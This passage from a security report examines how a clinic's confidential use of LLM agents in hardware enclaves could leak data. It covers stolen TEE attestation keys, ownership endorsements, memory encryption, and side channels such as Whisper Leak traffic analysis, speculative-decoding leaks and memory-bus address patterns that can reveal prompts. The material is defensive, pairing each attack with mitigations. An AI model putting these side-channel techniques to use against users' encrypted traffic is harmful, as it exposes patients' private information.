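All these methods are limited because an endorsement shows who holds the machine but not whether the holder is honest. A cloud operator that extracts a key from its own endorsed server can forge evidence that carries an endorsed identifier and passes verification. The methods keep out strangers by trusting the operator's custody, which brings the operator partly back into the trusted computing base. A reader of the Ritual engineer's article asked whether it meant that TEEs do not work and customers should trust the cloud companies. The engineer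 answered that operators' physical custody closes the gap that TEE.fail exploits, but conceded that government pressure on operators remains a problem.

Sending confidential data to several operators increases the risk of a leak. If each operator independently has a 2 per cent chance of being compromised, sending the records to three of them raises the risk to almost 6 per cent. Using several operators does help with checking results, because one honest operator may be enough to expose a false answer. A clinic could use three enclaves to check a public guideline, but should send the patient's file to only one.

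### Revoking keys and changing the encryption

Verifiers can reject a stolen key once they know about the theft, but they may not learn of it, because copying a key leaves the original in place and the attacker has no reason to announce it. Elod asked Intel how to recover a machine after such a leak, how long revocation takes, and whether an inspection followed by a physical seal would restore trust. The post had received no reply by November 2025.

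Ownership endorsements could help operators recover from key theft. According to Ritual's review, a factory reset of the SGX platform gives a machine a new identifier, which invalidates its old endorsement. An operator could install a processor in a secure room and reset it before endorsing it. A key stolen from the processor's previous owner would then not match the new endorsement. This works only if verifiers require a current endorsement, and it doesn't protect against thefts after the reset.

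The most thorough remedy is to change the memory encryption so that the ciphertext varies with every write, even when the data and the address stay the same. If *v* is a value that changes each time, the processor would store

*C* = Enc(*k*; *a*, *v*, *d*)

and an observer could no longer match ciphertexts to known values. The processor has to keep track of *v* for every block of memory, which takes space and time. *TEE Anchor* notes that Intel has discontinued the personal-computer version of SGX that worked this way, partly for performance reasons, and considers it unrealistic to wait for a robust hardware fix as of 2026.

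The remedies cover different cases.

| Remedy | Key stolen from an outsider's machine | Key stolen from the provider's own machine | Records read on the clinic's rented machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership endorsement | Evidence fails | Evidence passes | No effect |
| List of individual processors | Evidence fails | Evidence fails unless that processor is on the list | No effect |
| Reset and new endorsement | Evidence fails | Evidence fails if the theft came before the reset | No effect |
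| Encryption that varies with every write | Makes the theft much harder | Makes the theft much harder | Makes reading much harder |

Only new hardware helps in the last column. Until it exists, the clinic can limit what an attacker would find by sending fewer records and ending the session promptly.

### What message sizes and timing reveal

An attacker may learn something useful without breaking any hardware. Language models usually stream their answers, sending one or a few word fragments at a time as soon as they are ready. Encryption hides the text but not the size of each packet or the pause before the next one.

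In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether these patterns reveal a conversation's topic to an observer, such as an internet provider, who can see the encrypted traffic but cannot change it. The two Microsoft researchers collected traffic from 28 language models and trained classifiers to recognise conversations on a chosen sensitive topic. CyberInsider's *Microsoft warns of Whisper Leak side channel on encrypted LLM traffic* reports that the data covered more than 21,000 queries per model.

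For many models, the classifiers scored above 98 per cent on a measure called AUPRC. It summarises two things across all possible settings of a classifier: the share of target conversations it finds, and the share of its alarms that are correct. The second share, called precision, matters most when the topic is rare. If *R* is the share of target conversations that the classifier finds, *f* the share of other conversations that it wrongly flags, and there are *M* other conversations for each target, then

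precision = *R* / (*R* + *M* × *f*)

With *M* = 10,000, a classifier that flags every target and 1 per cent of the rest would be right in only about 1 per cent of its alarms. McDonald and Bar Or report high precision even at this ratio, so their classifiers must raise far fewer false alarms. The classifiers infer topics but do not recover the text.

The results do not transfer directly to the clinic, because the study used chat questions, while the clinic's agents exchange long documents. The risk is still plausible, since an attacker might train a classifier on made-up appeals for cancer treatment and apply it to the clinic's traffic. The cloud operator and anyone on the network route can observe this traffic. The office's internet address already identifies the clinic, and staff numbers or appointment times may narrow down the patient.

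Microsoft's *Whisper Leak* (2025) describes work with several vendors on mitigations. TechNadu's *LLM Side-Channel Attack ‘Whisper Leak’ Exposes Encrypted Communications* reported that Microsoft, OpenAI and others had made fixes by the time of disclosure, but some vendors' models remained unprotected.

Methods that speed up a model can leak more information. In speculative decoding, the system guesses several word fragments ahead and keeps the correct ones, so the size of each step depends on how predictable the text is. Schneier on Security's *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs* quotes a study in which an observer used these patterns to identify users' queries. With the model set to vary its answers, accuracy ranged from 24 to 99.6 per cent across four versions of the technique, compared with 2 per cent for random guessing. The study proposes two defences, padding packets and sending word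 fragments in groups.

The clinic can go further because its local agent does not need to watch the draft appear word by word. The enclave agent can finish the draft, add filler and send it in one piece. With a block size *B* and a draft of length *L*, the encrypted message then has the length

*B* × ⌈*L*/*B*⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. If *B* is 32 kilobytes and drafts have between 5 and 25 kilobytes, every draft looks the same size. Sending at fixed times would also hide how long the model took. The cost is a little network capacity and a short wait, which matter less for an appeal than for a live chat. Padding the draft does not hide the enclave agent's searches, so its connections to outside tools need the same treatment.

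### What memory addresses reveal

The processor usually sends memory addresses unencrypted, even when the encryption of the data varies with every write. In 2020, Lee, Jung and colleagues showed in *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* that someone with physical access can use these addresses to reconstruct a program's access patterns. The reconstruction has gaps because requests served from the processor's cache don't appear on the memory bus.

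A language model's software converts a prompt into tokens by looking up entries in a large table, so its memory access pattern depends on the text. On Intel TDX, a malicious host can monitor these lookups and reliably recover a user's prompt from a single recording. Unlike the interposer attacks, this lets an operator read the prompt without opening the server. It is also more serious for the clinic than Whisper Leak, because it exposes the patient's name in the prompt and not just a topic such as "cancer treatment".

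Software can hide the memory access pattern with oblivious RAM, which moves data around and adds extra accesses so that the addresses no longer depend on the text, but this slows every lookup. The clinic could instead convert the records into tokens on its own server, so the enclave's processor wouldn't have to. But the de-identification filter inside the enclave still has to read ordinary text. If the way it searches a list of names depends on what it finds, its memory accesses could reveal the names it should remove. To prevent this, the filter's developers would have to make it follow the same sequence of accesses for every text of a given length.
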